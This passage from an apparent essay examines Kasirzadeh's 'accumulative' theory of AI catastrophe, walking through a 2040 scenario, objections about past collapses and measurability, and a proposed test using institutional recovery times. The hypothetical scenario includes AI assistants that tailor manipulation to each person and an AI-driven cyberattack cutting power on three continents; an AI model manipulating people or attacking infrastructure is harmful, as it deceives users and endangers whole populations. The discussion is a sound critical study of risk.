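Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative route with a scenario set in 2040. Fake videos and personalized propaganda have ruined public debate, surveillance has destroyed trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, governments facing crises at home can't organize a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

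Much of this scenario depends more on capable AI and hostile people than on mindless programs. Its AI assistants adjust their manipulation to each person's responses, and the attack on the power grids is coordinated. A version with only systems like feeds and trading programs would need an accident as its final shock, perhaps a worm that spread further than its makers intended.

In response to the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity, Kasirzadeh argues that the modern world is far more connected, so a local crisis can quickly become global, as COVID-19 did. Maersk's experience supports this, since the server that saved it happened to be offline. But help can also spread through these connections, and a software company can send a repair to millions of computers in a day.

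Another objection is that nobody could track so many small effects well enough to test the theory. Kasirzadeh answers that this complexity is a reason to build better monitoring and simulations. That is a sensible research plan, but it is not yet evidence that the risk is real. Researchers could usefully measure how long markets, hospitals and governments take to recover from shocks of similar size. If recovery times grew as these institutions came to depend more on AI, and other causes could not explain the change, that would support the accumulative theory in a way that evidence from feeds and markets does not yet.
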